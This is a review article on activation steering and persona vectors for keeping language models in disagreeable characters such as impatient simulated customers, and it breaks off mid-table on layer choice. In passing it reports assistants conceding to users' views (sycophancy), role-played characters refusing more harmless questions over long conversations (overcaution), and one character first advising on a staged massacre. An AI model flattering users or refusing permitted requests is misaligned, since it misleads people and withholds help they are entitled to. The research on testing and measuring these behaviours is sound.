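# Activation steering and persona vectors for holding language models to disagreeable traits

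## What is a disagreeable persona, and what does steering do?

Activation steering changes how a language model writes by adjusting the numbers the model computes as it produces text, without retraining it or changing its written instructions. Researchers mostly use the technique to strengthen or weaken a disposition, such as flattery or neuroticism. It might also keep a model in an unpleasant character, which is hard because developers train these models to be pleasant.

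Suppose a company wants to test its customer-service chatbot. Instead of paying people to complain to it, the company has a second language model play a customer whose parcel is two weeks late, with written instructions to be impatient and to doubt what the agent says. The customer's first messages are curt, but by the sixth turn it is thanking the agent for all its help, even though the parcel is still missing. Several research groups have measured how accommodating such simulated customers are.

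The character the company assigned is a persona. Disagreeable traits are dispositions that make someone less likely to go along with others, such as impatience, doubt, bluntness, stubbornness and self-interest.

### Who needs characters that stay difficult

People who build simulated users have the most obvious need for disagreeable personas. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test in which a language model plays an airline passenger or a shopper. When the agent made a mistake, the simulators tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. The agent also succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones, which the researchers call an "easy mode". On their 0–100 index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator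 scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7.

Politeness is a large part of the difference. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite wording, such as "please", "thank you" and apologies, in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of human ones. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated complaints about failed service, where real customers are often confrontational, and calls it a "Utopian Tendency". Because these are averages over whole conversations, they show that simulated customers are too polite but not whether they become more polite as a conversation continues.

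An easygoing simulated customer hides faults in the product being tested. *ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of shopping-support agents, varied the simulated customer's mood, patience and clarity on 20 tasks. The agent succeeded on 58.3% of single attempts when the customer was calm, patient and clear, 48.1% when only patience was changed to impatience, and 40.0% when the customer was angry, impatient and vague. The researchers picked those tasks because persona settings affect them strongly, so the drop on ordinary tasks is probably smaller.

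Most builders try to fix this in the instructions. The simulator prompt in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) requires the customer to show its assigned emotional state in every message. *Back in Style* (2026) gives each customer persona a "behavioural contract", part of which is meant to counteract the model's default assistant manner. Such instructions have some effect. In *Lost in Simulation*, telling simulated users to limit their politeness narrowed the gap for the human groups they had matched worst.

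*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated shoppers with real purchase outcomes and concluded that the simulators failed on the particular people whose willingness to buy declined during the conversation, and that general niceness was not the problem. Making every simulated customer equally cold would not fix that failure.

Other users want opposition for its own sake. A student can't get much practice from a debate partner that concedes after two exchanges, and a negotiator that gives way because the other side is friendly serves its client poorly. Social simulations need disagreeable people because real populations contain them. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), for instance, assigned its simulated humans high or low agreeableness, citing earlier work in which that setting strongly affected negotiation style and trust.

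### Low agreeableness, and what it does to a task

Agreeableness is one of the Big Five, the dominant scheme in psychology for describing personality. It runs from compassionate and cooperative at the high end to antagonistic and self-interested at the low end. The other four dimensions are openness (curious or conventional), conscientiousness (organized or careless), extraversion (sociable or reserved) and neuroticism (emotionally volatile or stable). *AgentWorld* (2026), a tool for testing chatbots on simulated users, gives each user a score between 0 and 1 on each dimension, and a tester can generate hundreds of users whose agreeableness clusters around 0.2.

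Lowering a model's agreeableness has very different effects on different tasks. The clearest evidence comes from *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, a study for the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) by Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026). They gave every model in a team the same list of seven adjectives, each preceded by "very": unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh, unsympathetic. Each team then did one of three tasks: three models wrote a computer game together, five developed a research idea, or two haggled over the price of a product.

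In GPT-4o's teams with no assigned personality, 56% of communicative acts acknowledged a colleague's contribution and almost none disagreed with it. Under the low-agreeableness instruction, acknowledgements fell to 7% and disagreements rose to 45%. Instructions for low conscientiousness or low openness produced no comparable change. The table shows the results of the work itself, first without the instruction and then with it. Milestones are the steps a team completed, as counted by a judge model, which is a second language model that scores output against a written rubric.

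| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Bargains that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.9 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 37% → 1% |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 → 8.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 | 18% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 31% → 0% |

(The paper's tables disagree about Claude's starting rate in bargaining; one gives 31% and another 40%.)

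Keluskar and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each team has to deliver. Code must follow the rules of the programming language however rudely the team members speak to each other, and those rules keep the work on track. A research idea has no such rules, so a team that never settles on anyone's proposal ends up with less. In bargaining, the trait affects the decision to accept an offer. GPT-4o's disagreeable negotiators still moved off their opening price in 90% of runs, compared with 95% normally, but they almost never reached a deal.

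The explanation is plausible, but the coding result is weaker than it looks. Three of the four models completed fewer coding milestones, but only Grok-3's drop was statistically significant, and the experiment had just five tasks. For GPT-4o, the data are compatible with anything from a slight gain to a large loss. The three jobs also differ in both team size and the form of the output, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either.

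The study includes a small pilot that placed one disagreeable member on a team of ordinary ones. GPT-4o's research teams reached 9.7 milestones with the disagreeable member in the lead position, close to the 10.5 of an ordinary team, but 4.2 with that member in the next position.

### Bluntness without abuse

Low agreeableness is easy to confuse with three similar dispositions. Suppose a shop's agent tells a customer that a refund takes ten days, but the published policy is five. A disagreeable customer might write, "Your own website says five days. I'm not waiting ten because you didn't check."

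Sycophancy is agreeing with a stated view whether or not it is correct, as when a customer says, "Ten days, of course, you know the policy better than I do." Some researchers define it more broadly. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), for example, includes flattery and approval. Under the narrower definition, a customer can be both cold and sycophantic ("Fine. Ten days."), so removing sycophancy from a model does not necessarily make it blunt.

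Assertiveness means holding a position, which a customer can do warmly: "Thanks for looking into this. The policy gives five days, so I do need the refund by Friday." Hostility means attacking the person. A customer who writes "Are you an idiot? Get me someone who can read" is no longer arguing about the refund.

In practice, models can disagree without being hostile. Under the seven harsh adjectives, GPT-4o's coding teams disagreed constantly without one hostile passage, whereas the hostile share of Claude Sonnet 4's passages rose from 11.6% to 43.1%. Keluskar and colleagues suspected that the adjectives caused part of the effect, so they wrote a milder version in which the model is "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and prefers efficiency to diplomacy. None of the three models whose messages they compared under this wording disagreed much, and Grok-3's balance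 between challenging and acknowledging colleagues hardly moved from its normal level. The milder wording still affected outcomes, as GPT-4o closed 16% of its bargains, compared with 37% for an ordinary negotiator and 1% for a harsh one.

Describing a disagreeable persona in harsh words can make some models abusive, while civil words may make others barely disagreeable. A control that adjusts the trait by degrees, without relying on the connotations of adjectives, would be useful.

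### What happens inside the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation, which typically contains thousands of numbers. Each layer reads from a shared running total, called the residual stream, and adds its own contribution to it.

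A persona is normally described in the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. The model turns the system prompt into activations in the same way as all the text that follows. By the sixth turn, a line telling the model to be impatient is one short passage among many.

Helpfulness tuning pushes models away from disagreeable traits. After a model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing, developers train it further by rewarding replies that people rate as helpful and pleasant. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes in three steps: train a model that can follow questions, collect people's preferences between replies and train a second model to predict them, then adjust the first model towards replies that the second one scores highly.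 Because the score applies to the whole reply, this training shapes manner as well as content. Lambert gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow, where a blunt reply tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it, while a warm one calls the panic a normal reaction before giving much the same advice. Lambert credits this stage of training with the warm, engaging style that users now expect.

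A disagreeable persona therefore requires a manner that training has generally discouraged. There is a hint of this in the COLM study, where instructions for *high* agreeableness barely changed how most of the teams communicated. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that the models were already close to the ceiling.

Steering directly changes the activations in a model's residual stream. A researcher has the model produce replies that show a trait, such as impatience, and replies that don't, records the activations for both sets, and takes the average difference between them. This difference is a direction in activation space, called a trait vector or persona vector. While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream, and the model continues computing from the altered activations. A larger multiple should make the replies more impatient, and subtracting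 the vector should make them less so. The method relies on the hypothesis that models represent high-level concepts as directions of this kind, which *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) sets out briefly. Steering is attractive for long conversations because the researcher can add the vector again at every token, on the sixtieth turn as well as the first.

The model still needs a written persona alongside the vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested many kinds of behaviour and found that steering shifts dispositions much better than it supplies knowledge. Adding a "Marie Curie" vector, for example, does not give the model her biography. Similarly, a vector might make the customer impatient, but the late parcel and the order number must come from the prompt.

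Steering also requires access to the model's internals. A company that sells a model through a website or a programming interface lets customers send and receive text, but not reach the activations in between. The company could steer its own model, but everyone else needs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the learned numbers so that others can run it on their own machines. This excludes many of the simulators in current use, since 18 of the 31 that Zhou and colleagues tested were proprietary. The restriction matters less than it might, because the simulator closest to real users in their study was DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model.

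### What a method has to achieve

A method for holding a model to a disagreeable trait, whether by prompt or by vector, has to do well on three measures. The first is how strongly the trait shows in the replies. Researchers usually have a judge model score this; *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, uses a scale from 0 to 100. The score means little unless it is compared with the same model's unsteered score, because some traits are strong to begin with.

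Persistence needs a separate measurement because a customer who is scathing in the first message and grateful in the sixth may still have an acceptable average score. The test also has to measure drift, which is the change between early and late turns.

Steering can also have side effects. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that part of a steering vector may lie outside the range of activations the model produces in normal use, and that this part may make the text incoherent. The damage can also be subtler. For example, a model steered to play an impatient customer might stay impatient but spoil the test by insulting the agent or getting the order number wrong.

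## Do prompted disagreeable characters soften as a conversation goes on?

Prompted characters usually soften, but how much depends on the model and the kind of conversation. In the clearest experiment, three commercial models were told to be sarcastic. Over 100 turns, two of them lost about 60% of the difference between their sarcastic and ordinary manners, and the third lost almost nothing. Steering is worth using only if it maintains the trait better than prompting does.

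### Sarcastic and cold personas over 100 turns

In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) used system prompts to tell DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash to play each of two unpleasant consultants. The sarcastic consultant had to be impatient and mildly mocking, and to imply that the user's questions were naive, while still giving sound advice. The cold one had to be machine-like, formal and procedural, with no empathy. Each prompt included three sample dialogues. The researchers also ran each model without a persona prompt to record its default manner.

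DeepSeek-V3 wrote the users' messages in advance, as 100 scripts of 100 messages each, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. The researchers replayed the same scripts to every model in every condition, which produced 90,000 replies. A judge model, guided by examples that five people had rated, scored each reply from 1 to 7 on five measures: harm, the negative emotion it would provoke, inappropriateness, empathic language and human-likeness.

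The prompts worked well at first, but their effects faded. Over the first 33 turns, the sarcastic prompt raised inappropriateness by 3.4 to 4.6 points above the default, and the cold prompt lowered empathic language by 2.6 to 3.2 points. In the fitted trend over 100 turns, the sarcastic persona's inappropriateness fell by 2.9 points in DeepSeek-V3 and 3.0 in GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.15 in Gemini. The cold persona's empathic language rose by 0.5 to 0.8 points in all three models.

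A falling score could mean several things. The persona might be wandering at random, or the later messages in a script might call for gentler replies from anyone. Reani and colleagues therefore compared each reply with the default model's reply to the same message at the same turn. If Y is the judge's score, the distance is

D = |Y(persona) − Y(default)|

averaged over the measures that the persona is meant to change. For the sarcastic persona these are harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness; for the cold one they are empathic language and human-likeness. Random wandering would make D rise about as often as it fell. A steady fall means that the model with the persona is becoming harder to tell apart from the model without it.

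| Model | Sarcastic: distance from default, early → late turns | Cold: distance from default, early → late turns |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |

However, the distance between a persona and the default can shrink because either one changes. For the sarcastic persona, the published trends imply that nearly all the change was in the persona. For the cold persona, the default seems to have changed too. DeepSeek-V3's cold scores rose by 0.82 points over 100 turns while the distance fell by 1.15, so the default replies must have become about 0.3 points cooler. The other two models show a similar gap between the two figures. Roughly a third of the cold persona's apparent convergence therefore comes from the default replies losing warmth, so the rise in the persona's own scores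 is a safer measure of how much it softened.

The drop in distance also varied with the subject of the conversation. The sarcastic persona's distance fell by 2.45 points in finance and 1.02 in entertainment. The cold persona's fell most in mental health, by 1.29 points, compared with 0.60 in entertainment.

The scoring might exaggerate the drift, because the researchers chose the judge's reference examples partly by persona and by stage of the conversation. This could have biased the judge toward rating later replies as less sarcastic. But Gemini's sarcasm scores barely changed under the same procedure, so the choice of examples probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

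### Two models told to disagree

*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied partners who respond to each other, unlike the scripted users, who could not react to being mocked. The researchers gave two copies of a model opposing personas, such as an impulsive character and a cautious one, and asked both to choose between options A and B. The copies then argued for ten rounds, ending each message with their choice. The researchers removed the choice before passing the message on, so each copy saw only the other's reasoning.

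Many of the prompts failed before the argument began. Copies of Ministral-3-14B and Qwen3.5-9B disagreed in their opening replies in only about 43% of scenarios, and copies of Gemma-4-12B and Gemini-2.5-Pro in about 69%. Among conversations that did open in disagreement, 18% of Ministral's still ended that way, along with 25% of Qwen's, 22% of Gemini's and 61% of Gemma's. (The paper describes the denominator of these closing figures in two ways; this is the reading in its text, and it fits the other statistics better.)

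Pooled over many conversations, agreement grew in a regular way. Simhi and colleagues modelled it as a Markov process, in which the chance of agreeing in the next round depends only on whether the pair agrees now. Let b be the chance that a disagreeing pair comes to agree in the next round, and a the chance that an agreeing pair falls out. For pairs that start in disagreement, the share agreeing after t rounds is

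p(t) = b/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^t]

This curve differed from the observed rates by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a flat line. Because b is constant, a pair that still disagrees is as likely to settle in the eighth round as in the second under this model. The reasonable fit suggests that concessions did not become much more likely as the conversation got longer, although an average error of 7 points does not rule out some increase.

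These characters were not very stubborn to begin with. Their personas typically described a starting position and told them to engage with opposing arguments. The instructions for each round added that "it is natural and good to revise based on strong arguments" and told the models not to repeat themselves, which rules out one of the main ways people hold out in an argument. Some of the convergence therefore comes from following the prompt, and a character told never to give way might last longer. Ministral's results also include a lot of instability, since both copies changed their choice in the same round at least once in 48% of conversations.

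The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the models' activations to detect agreement. Just after a copy switched to its partner's choice, its activations still differed measurably from those in conversations where the pair had agreed from the start. The difference shrank over the next three rounds, so on average the models' written answers switched before their activations fully matched.

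In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025, EMNLP) asked the more basic question of whether a reader can recognize the assigned personality at all. GPT-4o debated GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B or DeepSeek-67B on 100 topics. Each debater's system prompt set all five Big Five traits to "High" or "Low". Judge models then read a debater's messages and guessed the settings.

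Three of the judges identified high agreeableness considerably more often than low agreeableness. Debaters assigned low agreeableness may have failed to express it, or the judges may have failed to recognize it. The debate partner also seemed to matter. On a separate measure based on word categories, GPT-4o expressed its assigned agreeableness correctly 52% of the time against DeepSeek, compared with 68% and 65% against the other two partners. DeepSeek often failed to follow the debate instructions, so the lower rate may be due more to its erratic behavior than to its persuasiveness.

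The study did not compare early turns with late ones, so it does not show that disagreeableness fades, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of drift. The published totals work out to only eight or nine messages per debate, split between the two speakers. The study does show that prompted disagreeableness can be weak or hard to recognize.

### Longer conversations and attractor states

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) helps show whether traits other than sarcasm and coldness also fade. The study had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. Several of the characters are disagreeable, including the conceited hunter Gaston and the computer HAL 9000, which turns on its crew. The models ranged from 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 to Gemini-2.5-Flash.

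Each character took part in two kinds of conversation. In one, an interviewer asked about its life and opinions. In the other, it answered requests that real users had sent to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon. The user's messages were again fixed in advance. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the character's background, style, and whether the model stayed in character.

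All three scores fell. When the character was handling requests, the scores were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered. In interviews, the drop became significant only in the final rounds. The models also answered personality questions at ten points in each conversation. Over time, their answers moved away from the character's known Big Five profile and towards those the same model gave with no persona.

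A comparison of wording also found that, by the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the persona's replies from default ones. This agrees with the distance measure in the study of sarcastic and cold consultants, since in both cases the character faded into the ordinary assistant.

The consultants and fictional characters in these two experiments were all answering someone else's questions, whereas a simulated customer is the one who wants something. Having a complaint might sustain impatience better than answering a stranger's request for a recipe, but these results don't show whether it does.

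Some researchers call the end point of a long conversation an attractor state, a pattern of behaviour that a model settles into whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such states in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model supporting a claim and the other opposing it. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and wording, then subtracted the average for its topic to compare debates across topics.

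When both debaters were copies of the same model, their replies started in a shared region and moved towards a region characteristic of that model. The main separation score is weak evidence for this. It compares the distance between two models' final replies with the spread within one model's, and its formula gives a value above 1 even when the two groups overlap completely. There is better evidence in two other results: repeated runs returned to similar regions, and the models also separated when they debated in neutral roles. Where the replies end up therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the side it was told to take.

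When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's usual end point, though some moved more than others. Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily moved. A simulated customer may therefore sound different depending on which agent it talks to. The 384 numbers don't measure agreeableness, so a model's usual end point isn't necessarily agreeable.

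### Where characters hold, or become less obliging

Some models drift little. Gemini-2.5-Flash was almost as sarcastic after 100 turns as at the start. Gemma-4-12B kept most of its opening disagreements for ten rounds, and each copy changed its choice an average of only 0.26 times per conversation, compared with 2.48 for Ministral. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models lost less of their character than smaller ones, but even the largest they tested lost a significant amount.

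The same Gemini model that stayed sarcastic grew warmer when told to be cold, so holding one persona doesn't guarantee holding another. A character can also become *less* accommodating as it fades over a long interview. Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked their characters a standard set of safety questions at different points, including harmless questions that sound dangerous. The characters refused more of the harmless ones as the interviews went on, which is a kind of resistance, but not one that would help in a test of customer service. Gemma-3-27B, playing the scheming Mary Sibley, at first gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show, but refused after 102 rounds.

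### Why characters soften

The studies suggest three possible causes. The persona instruction may lose influence as other text accumulates, the character may become more agreeable in response to its partner's behaviour, or helpfulness tuning may make it pleasant again. All three could operate together, but each leads to different predictions.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that accumulating conversation dilutes the persona description. Their longest dialogues ran from 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, while the description stayed a single paragraph. The dialogues fit within every model's context window, so the description was still in the input.

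The content of a conversation must affect how much a persona weakens, not just its length, because practical requests eroded the characters more than interviews did even when the dialogues had equal numbers of tokens. Some instructions must also be more durable than others, since Gemini's sarcasm survived the same user messages that wore down its coldness. Simple dilution by added text does not easily explain that difference.

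The most direct test would be to repeat the persona instruction late in the conversation. If the character returned at full strength, dilution would be the likely explanation. Neither the consultant study nor the fictional-character study did this. The consultant results are especially hard to interpret because Reani and colleagues used a sliding window, which limits how much of a long conversation the model sees at once. They don't report the window's length or whether the persona instruction always stayed inside it. If the instruction sometimes dropped out, its absence alone could explain the drift.

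The conversation partner may also soften the character. An agent that apologizes and offers a refund gives an impatient customer less to be impatient about, and its friendly messages become part of the text that the customer's model is continuing. Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's observation that when two copies of its Claude Opus 4 model talked to each other, more than 90% of the conversations passed through philosophy and mutual gratitude and ended in symbolic exchanges. A related explanation that has been proposed for this is that each copy was returning a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone.

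Characters also softened with scripted users who could not react to them, so drift doesn't require concessions from the partner. But a partner can add to it. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, ran five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese between simulated users and 13 assistants. The users either kept asking for the assistant's opinion or argued for a position without asking. The median rate at which assistants ended up siding with whichever view the user held was 50% when users asked and 79% when they argued.

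Every conversation had five turns, so the number of turns can't explain the difference. Some of it may come from the scoring, because the judge looked for stated opinions in one condition and for concessions in the other. The assistants also had no persona to maintain, and their users were arguing for a position rather than conceding. The experiment shows that a partner's behaviour can quickly produce agreement, but not that a partner's kindness gradually softens a hostile character.

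A cleaner test would keep the persona and conversation length fixed and vary only the partner, who might concede, hold firm or be rude. It would also need to separate the effect of the partner's messages from that of the character's own earlier replies. Even with a scripted user, one mild reply becomes part of the history and may make the next reply milder. Researchers could check this by replacing the softened replies with fully disagreeable ones and seeing whether the character becomes disagreeable again. Luz de Araujo and colleagues already feed models prepared histories, which would suit this test, but in their study each model received histories it had generated itself.

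Reani and colleagues favour the third explanation, that the effects of helpfulness tuning return over time. They take the sharper softening in subjects such as finance and mental health as a sign that this pressure is strongest where a rude reply is riskiest. But the scripts also differed by subject, and any writer has more reason to be gentle with a frightened patient than with someone asking about films.

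The fact that models drift back to their default behavior doesn't identify the cause either, because a model whose persona has faded for any reason will behave as it would without one. Helpfulness tuning explains why that default is pleasant, but not necessarily why the persona faded. A preference for pleasantness also can't easily explain why the fictional characters lost track of their own backgrounds as well.

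An obvious test is to give the same persona and conversation to a model before and after helpfulness tuning, but Reani and colleagues tested only tuned models. Nogueira and colleagues cite Hong and colleagues (2025), who found that this kind of training increased sycophancy in multi-turn conversations. That finding makes the explanation more plausible, but giving in to a user's view is not the same as losing an assigned character.

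Another test would be to compare the cold consultant with a warm persona that starts equally far from the model's default. If the warm persona kept its manner for 100 turns while the cold one softened, the instruction's age could not be the reason, and training would be the more likely explanation. Reani and colleagues did not include a warm persona in their comparison.

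## How is a trait vector made and applied?

Researchers make a trait vector by contrasting text that shows the trait with text that doesn't, so the vector's quality depends on the examples. They then add it at every token the model writes, hoping to keep the trait from softening, whatever the cause.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced an early version of the method that used a single pair of opposed prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues used hundreds of pairs so that the quirks of individual pairs would average out. Making a vector took them less than five minutes on one GPU, because the model only reads text and needs no training.

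The usual method for character traits now comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which automated the writing of the examples. Its main steps were still in use when *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* appeared in September 2026.

### From a description to a set of replies

Making a trait vector starts with a short description of the trait. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made vectors for both ends of each Big Five dimension. They called low agreeableness "self-interested" and described it as being competitive, skeptical and direct, putting personal goals first, and valuing independence over conformity. Every later step depends on this wording, so the resulting vector will mix several dispositions that someone testing a chatbot might want to control separately.

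A language model then turns the description into five pairs of opposed system prompts, 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, and a scoring rubric for a judge model. Feng and colleagues used half of the questions to make the vector and the other half to test it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote their material, but the writer doesn't have to be a large model. Vectors made with prompts from a Qwen2.5 model with about a billion parameters scored 8.93 on a personality benchmark, compared with 9.60 for vectors made with Claude's prompts.

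The prompts used to make a vector show what it represents better than its label does. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) made an "impolite" vector with prompts that included one asking for bluntness rather than insults: "Be direct and blunt without concern for social niceties or courtesy." Their "sycophantic" prompts told the model to agree with people even at the expense of accuracy, and the opposing prompts asked it to be candid.

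The questions must allow answers that show the trait and answers that don't. For an empathy vector, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn asked the model how it would support a close friend who had just lost a job (*Neural Transparency*, 2025). For an impatient customer, a suitable prompt might be an agent's request to wait another ten days.

The researcher has the model they plan to steer answer the questions under both kinds of prompt. Karny and colleagues combined ten system prompts with 40 questions, which gave 400 replies. Some replies don't follow the prompt, as when a model told to be blunt apologizes anyway. A judge model scores every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researcher discards replies that score below 50 under prompts for the trait or above 50 under prompts against it. Wu and Henriksson also discarded replies that scored below 50 for coherence.

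Filtering can leave the two sets of replies with different mixes of subjects. Suppose the model can be blunt about late parcels but not about bereavement. After filtering, the blunt replies are mostly about parcels while the accommodating replies cover both subjects, so the difference between the sets reflects subject matter as well as manner. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoids this by keeping a question only if both of its replies pass the filter.

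### Averaging, subtracting and adding

The researcher next runs each prompt and its finished reply through the model and records the residual stream at every layer. At each layer, this gives one activation per token, and the researcher averages these into one list of numbers per reply. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which extracts vectors for traits such as "acerbic", averages over the tokens of the reply and leaves out those of the system prompt and the question.

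The prompt still affects the reply's activations when its own tokens are left out, because the model computes those activations with the prompt in its input. The vector may therefore partly represent having been told to be acerbic, as well as writing acerbically.

At each layer, the trait vector is

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

where "positive" refers to the replies that show the trait and "negative" to those that show its opposite. To steer, the researcher picks a layer and changes each activation h there to

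h' = h + αv

The steering coefficient α (alpha) sets the strength and sign of the push, and the next layer receives h' in place of h.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose that two blunt replies have average activations of (2, 1) and (4, 1), and two accommodating replies have averages of (1, 1) and (1, 3). The blunt mean is (3, 1) and the accommodating mean is (1, 2), so

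v = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1)

While the model is writing a new reply, its activation for the current token is h = (1, 2). With α = 0.5, steering changes this to

h' = (1, 2) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (2, 1.5)

The projection shows how far the activation has moved towards bluntness. We calculate it by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in v, adding the results, and dividing the total by the length of v, which is √(2² + 1²) = √5, or about 2.24.

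- Before steering: (1 × 2 + 2 × −1) / √5 = 0
- After steering: (2 × 2 + 1.5 × −1) / √5 ≈ 1.12

Steering raises the projection by α times the length of v, here 0.5 × 2.24 = 1.12, whatever the activation was before. It adds the same amount to a reply that is already blunt as to one that has drifted into thanking the agent. A steered character can still soften if its unsteered activations drift far enough, because steering doesn't hold the projection at a fixed level.

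The toy example also shows why the filter matters. Suppose the blunt set included a third reply that was actually accommodating, with an average of (1, 2). The blunt mean would become (2.33, 1.33), and v would shrink to (1.33, −0.67). It would point in the same direction but be a third shorter, so α = 0.5 would give a weaker push.

Researchers also choose which tokens to steer. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, added it at every token, including those in the prompt. In a long conversation, steering every token also changes how the model processes the persona instruction and the other party's messages.

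### Prompted replies, handwritten pairs and answer letters

The baseline replies can come from an ordinary assistant instead of one prompted to show the opposite trait. *BILLY* (2025) compares a persona with an ordinary helpful assistant, and the vectors Kelkar and colleagues used for roles such as Skeptic also have the default assistant as their baseline. This may make little difference for a disagreeable trait, because the default assistant is already close to the opposite of blunt.

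Both versions can capture only as much of the trait as a prompt can bring out. This seriously limits their use for disagreeable personas, because models told to be disagreeable often express the trait weakly.

He, Kumar and colleagues (2025) avoided this limitation in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* by using hand-written replies. They wanted to simulate impatient, skeptical, confused or incoherent customers, and needed only four pairs of replies for each trait. In one pair, an agent has told the customer to deactivate an old device before using the new one. The ordinary customer agrees, while the skeptical one doubts that the old device is causing the problem. He, Kumar and colleagues argue that a model doesn't need to have written the text itself, because once it has read the start of an impatient reply, it predicts that the rest will be impatient too. A vector can therefore, in principle,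 represent a manner that the model would rarely adopt unprompted.

The two replies in a pair should differ only in the trait, but the published examples don't meet this standard. All four skeptical replies begin "Let me be very skeptical here", and none of the ordinary ones do. Averaging over so few pairs doesn't remove that phrase, so the vector may partly represent announcing one's skepticism. The examples for confusion are worse, because most of them show anger or suspicion. One customer calls a delayed refund ridiculous, and another says a link sounds like a scam. A vector made from these examples could produce a hostile customer when the tester wanted a confused one.

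*Persona Non Grata* (2026) controls the differences more tightly, using 200 pairs of sentences for each Big Five trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. It reads the activation at the last token. To get the low end of a trait, it reverses the vector for the high end, which assumes that self-interest is the exact opposite of compassion inside the model. Feng and colleagues made separate vectors for the two ends of each dimension and found that they pointed in strongly opposed directions, so the assumption seems reasonable as an approximation.

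Panickssery and colleagues built pairs of contrasting prompts from multiple-choice questions. For sycophancy, each question gives the user's opinion and two answers, one of which agrees with it. They added "A" to one copy of the question and "B" to the other, then subtracted the activations at one letter from those at the other. The two prompts are identical up to that letter, so the comparison is well controlled.

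However, the vector can also pick up the difference between the answer letters. If "A" is the sycophantic answer in a share q of the questions, the vector includes (2q − 1) times the usual difference between the model's activations for "A" and "B". This term is zero when q is one half, but at 60% a fifth of the difference remains. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) removes the problem by reordering the options so that both members of a pair end in "A".

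A more basic limitation for disagreeable characters is that an answer letter has no tone, so the contrast captures the decision to side with the user but not curtness or impatience. Panickssery and colleagues did find that their vectors affected free text. When a user proposed eating only dessert, subtracting the sycophancy vector made the model advise against it, but the reply wasn't blunt and still began by acknowledging the user's enthusiasm.

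These papers used different models, traits and tests, so their results don't show which kind of contrast works best. Carefully matched replies seem the most promising for an impatient or blunt customer, because they contain the manner the tester wants and don't rely on the model to produce it.

### Choosing a layer

The recipe produces a separate vector for every layer. According to Lambert's summary, Chen and colleagues use the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

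Feng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers. They steered towards each of ten traits at five different layers, always with α = 1, and had a judge model score the replies from 0 to 100. The table shows the average for all ten traits and the scores for two of them. (The unsteered average is calculated from the ten published scores.)

| Steered layer | Average of ten traits | Careless | Self-interested |
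|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
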